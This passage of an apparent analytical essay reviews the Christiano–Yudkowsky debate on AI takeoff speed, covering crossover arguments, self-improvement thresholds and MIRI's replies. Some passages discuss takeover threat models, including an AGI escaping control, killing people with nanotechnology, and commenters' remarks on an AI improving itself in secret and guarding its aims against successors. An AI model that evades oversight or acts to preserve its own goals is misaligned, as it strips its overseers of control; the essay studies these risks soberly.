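The fourth claim is about what follows if Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's order. People would then have superhuman help with alignment in time to use it. They would have to make the helping systems safe enough, but wouldn't need to solve the whole alignment problem beforehand. Yudkowsky's arguments that people must solve so much of it by themselves would lose important support.

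This reasoning has a gap. The "other domains" could include dangerous ones, and AI could become superhuman at one of those before it was much use for alignment. Soares and Bensinger allow that if the first AGI has a complex and clumsy mind, it might work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it can improve itself. Yudkowsky could therefore give up the order that Christiano attributes to him and still expect people to get little help. Christiano partly answers this in his second disagreement, where he writes that by the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed them in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He discusses whether alignment would advance too in his seventh disagreement. He seems to have had some doubts himself, since he later retracted a statement in the 22nd that AI would make human contributions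 to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of the world.

### How fast gradual progress could be

Christiano still expects change to be fast. He thinks the world will become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of AI first having a large impact, and that people in general "wildly overestimate" how long this will take. He adds that AI could very easily go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to a large majority of it within a few years.

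Christiano described to Filan a simple calculation that shows how this can happen without a sudden breakthrough. It assumes that people and AI systems are interchangeable, that the amount people can get done grows by a couple of percent a year, and that the amount AI can get done doubles every year. In the table, human output grows by 2 percent a year and AI output starts at one hundredth of human output, a starting point chosen only for illustration.

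| Year | Human output | AI output | AI's share | Growth of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.16 | 13% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 36% | 38% |
| 8 | 1.17 | 2.56 | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 10.24 | 89% | 90% |

AI's share of the work rises from about an eighth to more than two thirds in four years, although AI's own growth rate never changes. This calculation, too, leaves out feedback. If AI also sped up AI progress, the later years would go faster still. Christiano called the assumption of interchangeable workers very unrealistic, but he expected the basic pattern to hold in better models.

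The annual doubling comes from his estimate that, in 2021, the cost of doing the same thing with AI was halving roughly every year. Halving the cost of an AI researcher is more like doubling the number of researchers, whereas halving the cost of running the network in a self-driving car doesn't change much. He acknowledged many bottlenecks, but didn't think there were enough to stop further doublings from having very large effects.

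Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance it would take only a month. He was much less sure when this period would begin. He put the chance that AI would let people do most things much faster at 5 or 10 percent within ten years, about 25 percent within twenty and about 50 percent within forty.

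Tom Davidson's model gives a takeoff of similar length. According to the blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. Davidson considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for this.

In the section "Slower takeoff means faster progress" of his 2018 essay, Christiano says the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, not after. On the gradual view, more of the change happens before that point, so the world starts to look strange earlier than it does on Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky worked through this section when the two debated in September 2021.

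### Whether ordinary research has to be gradual

Christiano moves quickly from how AI systems will do research to how fast that research will advance. Human research has usually advanced gradually, but some of the reasons don't apply to AI. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Once a laboratory has trained a network that can do the same work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Christiano himself relies on this difference when he writes that high speed and low cost will probably let AI transform the world well before it understands much more than people do.

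The mixed teams he describes could also speed up unevenly as AI takes over more of their work. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, and AI does its share in almost no time. If AI does half the work, the project takes 50 days. If it does 90 percent, the project takes 10 days, and at 99 percent it takes one. The project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast, where f is the fraction of the work that AI can do. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. A laboratory that automated an equal additional share of its work each year would see modest gains for a long time and much larger ones near the end.

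Two things soften that ending. AI will probably do the last human tasks badly before it does them well, so people can hand them over gradually. Every project also involves waiting for experiments. If 20 of the 100 days go on training runs that AI can't shorten, the project can never go more than five times as fast, however many copies the laboratory runs. AI researchers could avoid some of this waiting by choosing better experiments, but they can't skip every experiment.

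A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects AI to improve steadily until it can do research on its own, because available chips and investment change slowly. After that, a jump to superintelligence could be feasible within months, using the chips that already exist by then. The commenter's reason is serial speed, meaning how quickly a system can take one step of thought after another. Faster thinking helps a system little while it has to wait for people to make the decisions, but a great deal once it can make them itself.

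The AI systems in this scenario do the kind of research Christiano describes, only much faster, so his first claim could be right and his second wrong. His reply depends on how much of the work AI is already doing, and how fast progress is, when AI catches up with human researchers.

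## How fast progress is when AI overtakes human researchers

The crossover point is the moment at which AI systems contribute as much to AI progress as human researchers do. Christiano argued that progress at that moment will run at a familiar speed. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this on the first day of their 2021 debate and returned to it a week later, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, joined them. Christiano's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

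1. AI systems get continuously better at making further AI progress without human input.
2. They start out much slower at it than human researchers and end up much faster.
3. The pace set by human researchers doesn't change abruptly in the meantime.
4. So when AI overtakes people, its pace roughly matches the human pace just before.

Suppose AI starts by contributing 1 percent as much as people do, and its contribution doubles every six months. It catches up after between six and seven doublings, or about 3.3 years. Total progress is then twice as fast as it was with people alone, up from 1.25 times as fast a year earlier, and it reaches five times as fast a year later. Christiano expected this acceleration. He described total progress as x + y, where y, the AI part, grows faster than x, the human part.

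Suppose someone predicts that AI will be ten times as fast as people when it overtakes them. If its speed doubles every six months, it was already as fast as people 20 months earlier, so it overtook them then. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people when it takes ten seconds to double in capability, and not when it takes a year. An AI that doubles in ten seconds would be about three million times as fast as people, and at the same rate of progress it would have matched them nearly eleven years earlier.

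Christiano's argument only covers the speed of progress at the crossover. In the second conversation, transcribed by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he guessed that AI output would double every year until AI took over, and that the next doublings would take six months and then three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year. His argument is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion within a year of the crossover.

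### The longer version in "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to develop than the technology itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AGI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast as the better one would bring. By the same reasoning, he argued that AI will speed up AI development slightly, then significantly, before it does so radically.

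In his response to the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that every technology has precursors but denied that they have nearly the same effects. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of the ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and that flying became an ordinary industry as it improved. This is a good reply about economic impact, but it doesn't settle how suddenly an ability can appear.

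The first AI tools for AI research were weak and only partly useful. Christiano predicted in 2021 that there would be "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". That has happened, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Christiano's correct prediction counts less against Yudkowsky than it otherwise would, because Yudkowsky also expected primitive but useful systems to come before the dangerous ones.

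Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently when k is 0.999 and when it is 1.001. But the formula for the total number of improvements, 1/(1 − k), partly supports Christiano's view. At k = 0.999, each improvement people make leads to a thousand in total, and AI is already making nearly all of them. At k = 1.001, growth is slow at first, and the number of improvements per round takes about 700 rounds to double. If a laboratory passed through this range gradually, observers would see an enormous effect before k reached 1. They would get no such warning if k jumped from 0.5 to well above 1, and the formula can't be used to predict whether it will.

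### Comparing the two speeds

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure these speeds, and asked what would be on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested two measures. The first is how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. He cited OpenAI figures showing that it halved in a little over a year for a standard image-recognition test. The second is how the quality of the output, or the revenue from it, changes when spending is held fixed. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be interesting to know, but saw no obvious connection between it and anything important.

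His doubt has some force, since progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society. The crossover argument requires a measure of the research itself, and Christiano chose the output of the whole field. He counted AI as doubling the speed of research if it let the field achieve twice as much with all its real bottlenecks included.

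Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors could then prevent the doubling from ever happening. Christiano said that if human gatekeepers delayed everything that much, his prediction would have been wrong. He also conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. In the example above, if a laboratory kept its AI systems out of research until two years after they could have matched its staff, its research would jump to 17 times the old speed as soon as it let them in.

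### How long the crossing takes

A continuous curve can still be very steep. AI might match human researchers in the afternoon and be far ahead of them by evening, and the conclusion about equal speeds would still be true. So Christiano also needs a reason to expect AI's pace to rise slowly.

In the second conversation, Christiano proposed measuring an AI by how long it would take, working alone, to bring about an intelligence explosion. He thought this time would fall smoothly as AI improved, and guessed that it was halving each year. Both men agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap would be more than two years. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, or 13 years at Christiano's rate. By then, the AI needing two years would long since have finished its own explosion.

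But the graph can't be smooth all the way back. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 would not cause an explosion even with a billion times longer to think, and Christiano agreed that it would just keep producing web pages. At some point, then, the time an AI would need to cause an explosion falls from infinite to finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be fairly short, while Christiano expected it to be long and then to shrink. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

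Neither of them had a measurement of that number. Christiano thought that building an AI able to improve itself alone, but only very slowly, would be a big engineering project that nobody would take on because the result would be useless. If he is right, the slow versions on his graph might never exist as working systems, and people would have to judge how close AI was to improving itself alone from how much it helped human researchers.

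### When the last tasks hold up the rest

Adding the AI contribution to the human one assumes that each can progress without the other. If every project needs some work that only people can do, the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. The formula from the 100-day project, 1/(1 − f), then sets an upper limit on the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. Suppose that f, the share of the work that AI has taken over, rises steadily by ten percentage points a year:

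| Year | Share automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 times |

Doubling the speed of research takes five years, but going from 10 times to 100 times the original speed takes less than eleven months. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar pattern, with AI help shortening the early stages of AI development slightly and the later ones much more. The crossover is as unremarkable as Christiano says, since AI doing half the work only doubles the speed of research, and most of the gain comes later, when AI takes over the last few tasks.

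This is a problem for the premise that AI gets continuously better at making progress without human input. If AI can't do one essential task at all, it makes no progress alone, however good it is at everything else. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations and is worth almost nothing. Christiano thought GPT-3's stupidity mattered much more than the gaps in its abilities. Research is also easier to share with people than driving is, because an AI that gets stuck on an experiment can usually wait for help.

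More likely, AI can do the last task, but badly. Suppose a project takes people 100 days without AI. AI can do 99 days' worth of that work in almost no time, but needs 100 days for the last part, which a person finishes in one. AI working alone would take about 100 days, no faster than people without AI, while a mixed team would take about one day. The laboratory has no reason to remove the people until AI can do the last part as quickly as they can, and removing them at that point doesn't change how fast the project goes.

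Christiano makes this point in the 2018 essay when he writes that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been improving its output only modestly. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses, or how programs replaced people at Go. He is right about both, but in each case the machine took over the whole job, whereas laboratories are handing research to AI in pieces. Astral Codex Ten rejects the objection that no AI could do two thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it, noting that interns already do much of the work in some laboratories while a professor solves the hardest problems.

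So the crossover argument still holds, but the pace "just before" people leave may already be 100 times the old one. The final stage could then be very short. If AI's speed at the last task doubles with every six months of research at the old pace, closing a hundredfold gap would take 3.3 years at that pace. A laboratory working 100 times as fast would do the same research in about 12 days. Real laboratories would take considerably longer because they also have to wait for training runs.

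### Humans and earlier primates

Yudkowsky's main evidence that ability can jump is the rise of humans. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the technology in a human brain but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet it got from chimpanzees to people who build nuclear plants. He argued that a small change to a mind's design must therefore sometimes bring ability in many fields at once. AI developers might find such a change too.

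The comparison is an argument against the premise that improvement is continuous. Astral Codex Ten converts it into a rough timescale for AI. The seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged are a little over 1 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about a year. The blogger calls this conversion forced.

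Christiano answered in the 2018 essay that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. AI developers want useful systems, so they would look for such changes and adopt them early, while their systems were still weak in other ways. Astral Codex Ten compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions, but few companies would make that mistake.

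Richard Ngo named this reply in 2020, according to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argued more specifically that chimpanzees evolved without accumulated culture, so there was much less selection for a mind that could use general intelligence to develop technology. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and that only its genes carry information to the next generation. Culture removed this restriction for humans, and AI developers never had it because they can copy a trained network and train the next one on text that earlier systems wrote.

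Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had given a reason why AI might develop differently, and then treated smooth progress as the default. He has a point, because the human case shows that small changes can have very large effects. It remains uncertain whether developers would miss such a change until their systems were already powerful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

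They also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano guessed that it was mostly size, or the number of neurons, and noted that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. If size were enough, he thought, elephants or even dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, so primates must have had better mental "software" that made a bigger brain worthwhile. Christiano replied that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and Cotra said that they have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky accepted that if size did explain most of the difference, it would affect his views on takeoff.

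Christiano also supported the crossover argument with human history. He said culture would have overtaken evolution as a source of change when it was about as fast as evolution, not when it was already infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in early human history that happened. The question is hard to answer because genes and tools have no common unit of progress. *Homo erectus* does look like an intermediate case. According to Astral Codex Ten, it probably had language but not mathematics, and it spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do.

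Even if culture started slowly, it took only about 10,000 years to get from early attempts at improving human thinking to the first AI, which is almost nothing on an evolutionary timescale. Yudkowsky translated this into a month, or possibly an hour, for AI to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement. The translation is very loose, but it shows how quickly AI might improve after it matches the speed of human researchers.

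The primate comparison shows that smooth changes in design don't guarantee smooth gains in ability, but it doesn't make a jump likely in an ability that developers deliberately train. Christiano's reply is stronger for systems that developers train on research tasks than it was for the models of 2021, which learned mostly by predicting text and picked up research skills as a side effect.

### A neglected approach

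Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who later wrote *Foom and Doom 1*, raised a different problem in a 2022 comment on Christiano's post. He expected AGI to come from a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings work and uses that knowledge to plan actions that earn a reward. He thought the human brain worked in a similar way but the large language models of the time did not.

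Byrnes asked how long this approach would need, after attracting a very large share of the field's attention and money, before it could produce an AGI that escaped control. Two years or even no time at all seemed entirely plausible to him, but ten years seemed too long. When many people work on an approach, they soon find the easy improvements, and the leading models already use about as much computing power as anyone can provide. But in a neglected approach, several big improvements could come close together, and the resulting system might even be small enough to train on a university's computers.

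This is also an objection to the premise of continuous improvement. Byrnes accepted Christiano's rule that progress is smooth where many people are working, but denied that many people would be working on the approach that mattered. A faster-improving approach could then take the lead, as in the earlier example of the two curves.

Christiano's own figures for Go show how large such a leap can be. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero, its self-taught program, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress at the old rate, made in roughly five years. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that were probably too high, Christiano guessed that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before.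 He agreed that if AI improving AI followed the same pattern as AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast.

To defend this, he separately predicted that people would be spending heavily on all the relevant technologies by then. Byrnes's objection shows that total spending isn't enough, because people in a field can spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still put very little into one approach. It is also hard to say beforehand what counts as one approach. By 1903, for example, many people had worked on balloons and airships, but far fewer on aeroplanes.

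Byrnes's argument still requires the neglected approach to beat the mainstream one, which by then would have AI systems speeding up its research. Good early results would also attract money, so a leap could come without warning only if results looked poor until very late. Another reader replied to him that developers would turn language models into agents by improving their step-by-step reasoning. Developers have since done much of this, partly with reinforcement learning, which leaves less for a separate approach to add. But Byrnes had a different learning method in mind, and its absence so far doesn't rule it out. If a much better method exists, AI systems doing ordinary research might be the ones to find it.

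## What MIRI writers answered

MIRI's writers could answer the crossover argument by defending self-improvement as a special threshold. In 2022 Soares mostly gave up that claim and argued instead that a sudden change would come from something else.

Soares and Bensinger had written their essay for Ngo and other critics, a week before Christiano listed his disagreements. Christiano commented on it at length, and Soares replied. They discussed much of what Christiano's fourth disagreement covers, and Christiano gave reasons he had left out of his own post.

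### What the argument was for

The essay's defence is mainly historical. Soares recalls that when he entered the field, many people thought that AGI was impossible, that it could never exceed humans by much, or that it would naturally be good. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue even after AI could contribute to AI research. In Soares's summary, Hanson held that human power comes from shared culture, so a superintelligence couldn't surpass the rest of humanity.

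Recursive self-improvement was an answer to people who expected AI to stop near the human level. If an AI can do its designers' work, it can design something better than itself, and there is no obvious reason for that process to stop near the human level either. Soares and Bensinger say the important conclusion was that "sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve to heights that leave humans in the dust". They think this is true whether or not the first AGI is a seed AI. They call the argument conservative because AI might also overtake people without improving itself.

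Their example is AlphaZero. Yudkowsky had earlier drawn the same lesson from a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, which used none of the knowledge about Go that humans had built up over centuries and played better without it. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress, and that a better, simpler design had been enough to produce it.

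This is good evidence that AI can surpass what a human culture has accumulated. It is weaker evidence about research, because a Go program can play against itself millions of times and always find out who won, while researchers may wait weeks to learn whether an idea works. Human engineers also designed each new version. One reader suggested that self-play was a kind of self-improvement, since a stronger program gives itself stronger opponents to learn from. But according to a separate comment, the program improved only its training games, not the rest of the training process.

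Another reader agreed that AI would improve itself but denied that rapid growth follows. For growth to speed up, each gain in intelligence must make the next gain easier, and the reader thought nobody had established this. Even if it were true, greater intelligence might bring less and less practical benefit. Suppose an AI that predicts experimental results goes from 90 percent correct to 99 percent, and then to 99.9. Each step cuts its errors by 90 percent, but the first adds 9 correct predictions per hundred and the second adds fewer than one.

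The objection is fair against the word "rapidly" in the essay's conclusion. It is weaker against the claim that AI will eventually far surpass people, which is the claim Soares says most people rejected at the time.

### What Soares conceded

Soares and Bensinger say the big change in their thinking over the previous decade was the idea that people might "fumble their way" to a very dangerous AGI before it had improved itself much, in which case self-improvement would come too late to matter.

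MIRI writers still thought there was a decent chance that a system rewriting itself would matter early. Developers might have the first AI with general reasoning ability work on its own design and get a large boost. The essay adds that a system would probably be even harder to understand and align while it was changing itself.

Soares also accepted that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might go. In January 2015, he put the chance that it would lead to AGI at 10 to 40 percent. By his account, he and Yudkowsky changed their minds more than many of their colleagues did after DeepMind's success at Go in 2015 and 2016. He gave more credit to people who had seen deep learning's potential earlier, such as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Even in 2022, he called it fairly likely, but not completely obvious, that the first AGI would come from something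 like deep learning.

He defended the earlier expectation of a seed AI as reasonable for its time, when it seemed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Instead, people found methods that produced a lot of intelligence while learning rather little about it.

### Whether MIRI meant to build one

A reviewer who later posted under the essay disputes its account of the history, arguing that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, discussed seed AI because it intended to build one. Around 2006 the institute said on its website it was seeking funds for a long-term project to create a recursively self-improving AI, which it called "a Singularity seed".

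The reviewer also quotes Yudkowsky's 2011 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky described how he and his colleagues tended to picture an intelligence explosion. In their picture, a small team of programmers has some deep new insights, combines them with published work, and goes down to the basement for a while to create an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to the explosion.

The reviewer has the stronger case. The institute went beyond answering Kurzweil when it asked donors to pay for a seed AI, and Yudkowsky had proposed such a project as early as 2000. The essay acknowledges that seed AI was his top guess before deep learning took off, but it plays down how much of the institute's thinking followed from that guess, including the idea that an intelligence explosion would begin with a small team in a basement. Large networks have made that much less likely, because training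 the leading ones takes far more chips than a small team could afford.

The general argument doesn't depend on why people first made it. If AI systems can do AI research, they can speed it up, whatever the Singularity Institute planned to build. The history matters more for judging the details of Yudkowsky's account, such as the lone system and the lack of warning, because those came partly from a design that nobody has built.

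Christiano also corrected the essay's history, saying that Hanson had never denied that AI would eventually improve AI very fast. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson speculated that within a few years of the first computer copies of human brains, stranger AI systems might double their own productivity in a few weeks. But he expected the brain copies to transform the world first. The essay's concession is similar, because in it too something else transforms the world before self-improvement does. A participant on Yudkowsky's side replied that which comes first is important, and that Hanson's prediction that it would be brain copies now looked poor.

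### Why AI research in particular?

Christiano thought the essay had missed the main question, which was why an AI would be so good at improving AI compared with human researchers and engineers. Improving AI is one of many things people do, so he argued that, unless there is a special reason, AI should become superhuman at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work.

He expected a lot of variation between tasks, and guessed that AI would be superhuman at 15 to 60 percent of them before it was superhuman at AI research. He called this range a made-up 50 percent confidence interval. If it was equally likely to be too high or too low, he was leaving about one chance in four that AI research would be among the first 15 percent. His post suggests a stronger position, calling the opposite view "mostly unjustified".

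He then described MIRI's picture as he understood it. An early AI can improve some parts of its own design but not others. It makes fast progress and then slows down, because it still relies on the parts that people designed. Later, perhaps because of a single innovation, it can improve enough parts that each round of gains is larger than the last, and from then on it needs no human help. Until then, people still do most research and the world looks fairly normal. The AI's improvements are so unlike ordinary research that other laboratories can't use them.

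Christiano himself did not expect such a moment. He thought that k, the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible, would be above 1 well before takeoff, and that even very weak systems could have a k above 1. In his view, the speed of takeoff depends on how long each round of improvement takes. If he is right, people can forecast that speed by measuring how fast AI improves while humans still do most of the work, and adjusting for how much AI is adding.

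Christiano also thought the evidence was favoring his view. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to have a special sense for code, the codic cortex, which would have been one reason for AI to take on AI research early. But the systems that were learning to program by 2022 used much the same styles and tools as people, and their progress looked similar to AI progress in other fields. Christiano estimated that this dispute accounted for about a quarter of his total disagreement with MIRI.

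### Soares's answer: other thresholds

Soares said that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for him, meaning that he would hold much the same view of the future without it. He didn't defend the codic cortex or argue that AI would be unusually good at AI research. In his view, natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold, after which a different process drove most of their progress. That process wasn't recursive self-improvement either, and he expected something like it to happen again with AI.

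In his account, the sudden change comes when an AI crosses the lowest of several thresholds. One is whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. Another is the level at which that particular AI can improve itself, and there may be more that nobody has foreseen. If the levels are T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, the change comes at min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …). The table gives an example with invented levels of ability:

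| | Small, clean AI | Large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Level needed for general ability | 70 | 70 |
| Level needed to improve itself | 40 | 90 |
| Level at which the sudden change comes | 40 | 70 |

The small AI can read its own design, so self-improvement comes first. The network is much harder to redesign, so general ability comes first, and self-improvement may then make the change larger. Soares said that developers didn't seem to be heading towards clean designs, and that self-improvement might not become relevant until after the period of greatest danger. His median guess was still that some self-modification would play a part. He also said that he, Yudkowsky or both had probably confused the different thresholds in the past, and apologised.

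Soares conceded a good deal here, because his argument no longer conflicted with Christiano's denial that being smart enough to improve itself is a crucial threshold for an AI. But he didn't concede that progress would be gradual, which is what Christiano mainly wanted to show. His answer also made it harder to say what people should look for. If self-improvement is the dangerous threshold, a laboratory can get some warning by measuring how much its AI systems contribute to research. But those measurements may look ordinary until the AI crosses the threshold if it is one that nobody has identified.

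Christiano asked why Soares expected thresholds at all, and whether anything in current machine learning behaved that way or the whole case rested on the step from chimpanzees to humans. A participant who shared Soares's view pointed to the history of science. A field often comes together when many facts suddenly make sense. Founding a new field is a step from nothing to something, and one discovery can open the way to others. Humans also never evolved separate abilities for astrophysics, economics and biotechnology, but took up all of them within a few centuries. An AI that could do one science might therefore be able to do all of them at about the same time.

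The last part of this answer supports Christiano on one point. If the same general ability is behind every science, AI should become able to do AI research at about the same time as biology and physics, and there is no reason for it to happen much earlier. The answer adds, on MIRI's side, that these abilities might all arrive together and quickly. The sciences did appear quickly by the standards of human history, but they took many generations of work, so the comparison doesn't show that an AI would develop these abilities in days.

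Another reader gave Christiano an example from machine learning. As language models get larger, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. One model might produce no useful ideas when asked to combine two research papers from different fields, and the next might produce five. The reader also thought that an AI that understood neural networks, chip design and neuroscience together might make AI a hundred times more efficient. Christiano replied that AI would develop such things slightly faster than people before it developed them radically faster.

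The change in this example is abrupt partly because each model is asked only once. Suppose the earlier model has a useful idea in one attempt out of a hundred. Anyone who tries it once will probably conclude that it can't do the job, but a laboratory that runs a thousand attempts will get about ten useful ideas, if it can identify them. Christiano expected AI systems to work roughly this way at first, by trying many things and taking small steps. Checking a thousand ideas takes a lot of work, though, so the weaker model might have little effect on research even if its ability was measurable.

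### Predictions that could separate the two views

Christiano asked Soares and Yudkowsky what they expected over the next five years, a period that ends in the middle of 2027. He offered several predictions of his own in case they disagreed:

- AI systems that automate AI research will do recognisable programming and machine learning work. They will rely heavily on human oversight and on imitating people.
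- By the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year of value in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion.
- The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. New ideas might cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred.

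He was less confident about methods. He gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a reasonable judge, looking back, would credit most of the progress to bigger networks, better training data and objectives, steady improvements in design, and cleverer ways of combining many trained models into teams.

The prediction about value tests the order in which abilities arrive. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI could double the speed of research while doing very little for the rest of the economy. The prediction about budgets concerns where an intelligence explosion could start. If a project costs $500 million, an idea that makes it ten times cheaper reduces the cost to $50 million, which is still a lot for a small group. An idea that makes it a hundred times cheaper reduces it to $5 million, which many more groups could afford, including some that nobody was watching.

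Christiano thought, based on growth models and existing trends, that there was a reasonable chance of a "fast" takeoff, which he defined by the growth of world output. He thought a takeoff that lasted only weeks or came from a small team was very unlikely.

Soares didn't give competing numbers. He found it hard to predict what the field would achieve in general, and preferred to guess the result of a particular experiment before anyone told him. In the essay, Soares and Bensinger similarly ask critics to find out what MIRI expects before announcing that it was wrong. This is a reasonable request, but it leaves critics with little to check. Christiano said that if the two sides agreed about the next five years, MIRI shouldn't cite anything from those years as evidence for its view over his.

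Soares admitted that he was losing "a few Bayes points each day" to Christiano, meaning that Christiano had given a slightly higher probability to what kept happening. Christiano expected language models to keep improving in small steps, while Soares thought they might reach their limit at any time. Soares didn't think the difference amounted to much.

Small amounts of evidence can add up. Suppose Christiano gives a 99 percent chance each month that language models will keep improving, and Soares gives 95 percent. One month of improvement favours Christiano by a factor of only 1.04, but 60 in a row favour him by a factor of about 12. The total would be smaller if Soares sensibly became less worried about a limit as the months went by, but that would also bring him closer to Christiano.

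Soares doubted that language models could reach fully automatic programming, and said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. This isn't quite what he described, because writing code under human direction is easier than building a whole product alone. But coding assistants have made much of the progress that Soares doubted and Christiano expected.

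### Faster cycles and the size of a brain

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, answered Christiano more directly in a comment on his post. She accepted that AI improving AI would continue the work people already do, but expected the cycles to be faster because AI is free of limits such as the size of the human brain. Christiano replied that the speed at which people improve AI was the right guide, and that it suggested a takeoff lasting months or, more likely, years.

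A reader of the Soares and Bensinger essay illustrated Taylor's point well. A person might want a brain like their own with 80 percent more neurons in each small column of the cortex, but they would have to wait decades or centuries for biology to make this possible. An AI could immediately start experimenting with a copy of its own network that had 80 percent more neurons in every layer.

A larger network would still need more computing power. In a simple network, each neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so making every layer 1.8 times as wide gives about 1.8 × 1.8, or 3.2, times as many connections. Training the wider network on the same examples would take roughly 3.2 times as much computing power. Human researchers have also been making networks bigger for years, so the pace that Christiano wants to use as a guide already reflects the freedom from brain size.

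Taylor's argument is stronger when applied to the researcher. While people do the research, the networks get bigger but the researchers' minds do not. Once AI does the research, a bigger network can also be a better researcher, so the past pace of progress is a weaker guide to what happens next. The pace under human researchers is still a good guide to how fast the process starts. For the later stages, Christiano has to add the effect of better researchers. Whether the estimate is then months or years depends on how large that effect is compared with the effect of extra chips and training time.

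Two other comments under the essay suggest ways people might stay involved. One reader pointed out that an AI trying to improve itself in secret would have to make large changes without anyone noticing, and these two goals conflict. An AI that worked openly with its developers would probably improve faster in the early stages. The same reader added that most kinds of self-improvement are risky for the AI, since it can't be sure its successor will share its aims. An AI that cared about its aims might therefore be cautious about building a successor. Another reader thought it could still benefit from running more copies of itself.

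Another commenter predicted that AI systems would most often modify themselves by choosing the data for their own further training. They would also train larger models, but most of the progress would come from more computing power rather than new insights. This kind of self-improvement requires no understanding of the network's parameters and would fit easily into a laboratory's ordinary work.

### Kosoy's case for an early start

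Unlike Soares, Vanessa Kosoy still relied on self-improvement. Her December 2023 review of Christiano's post proposed the two curves, one for mundane AI help and one for AI designed to improve itself. She counts herself in the same broad camp as Yudkowsky and many MIRI researchers, which favours theoretical work and takes fast takeoff more seriously, though she disagrees with Yudkowsky on several points.

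Kosoy defends the order of events that Christiano rejects. She thinks AI could gain powerful self-improvement abilities early, while it was still fairly weak at other things, and that those abilities would immediately become the main source of further progress. Soares thought it quite possible that a clumsy network would become dangerous first and improve itself later. Because these two answers to Christiano differ on what comes first, an argument against one may not apply to the other.

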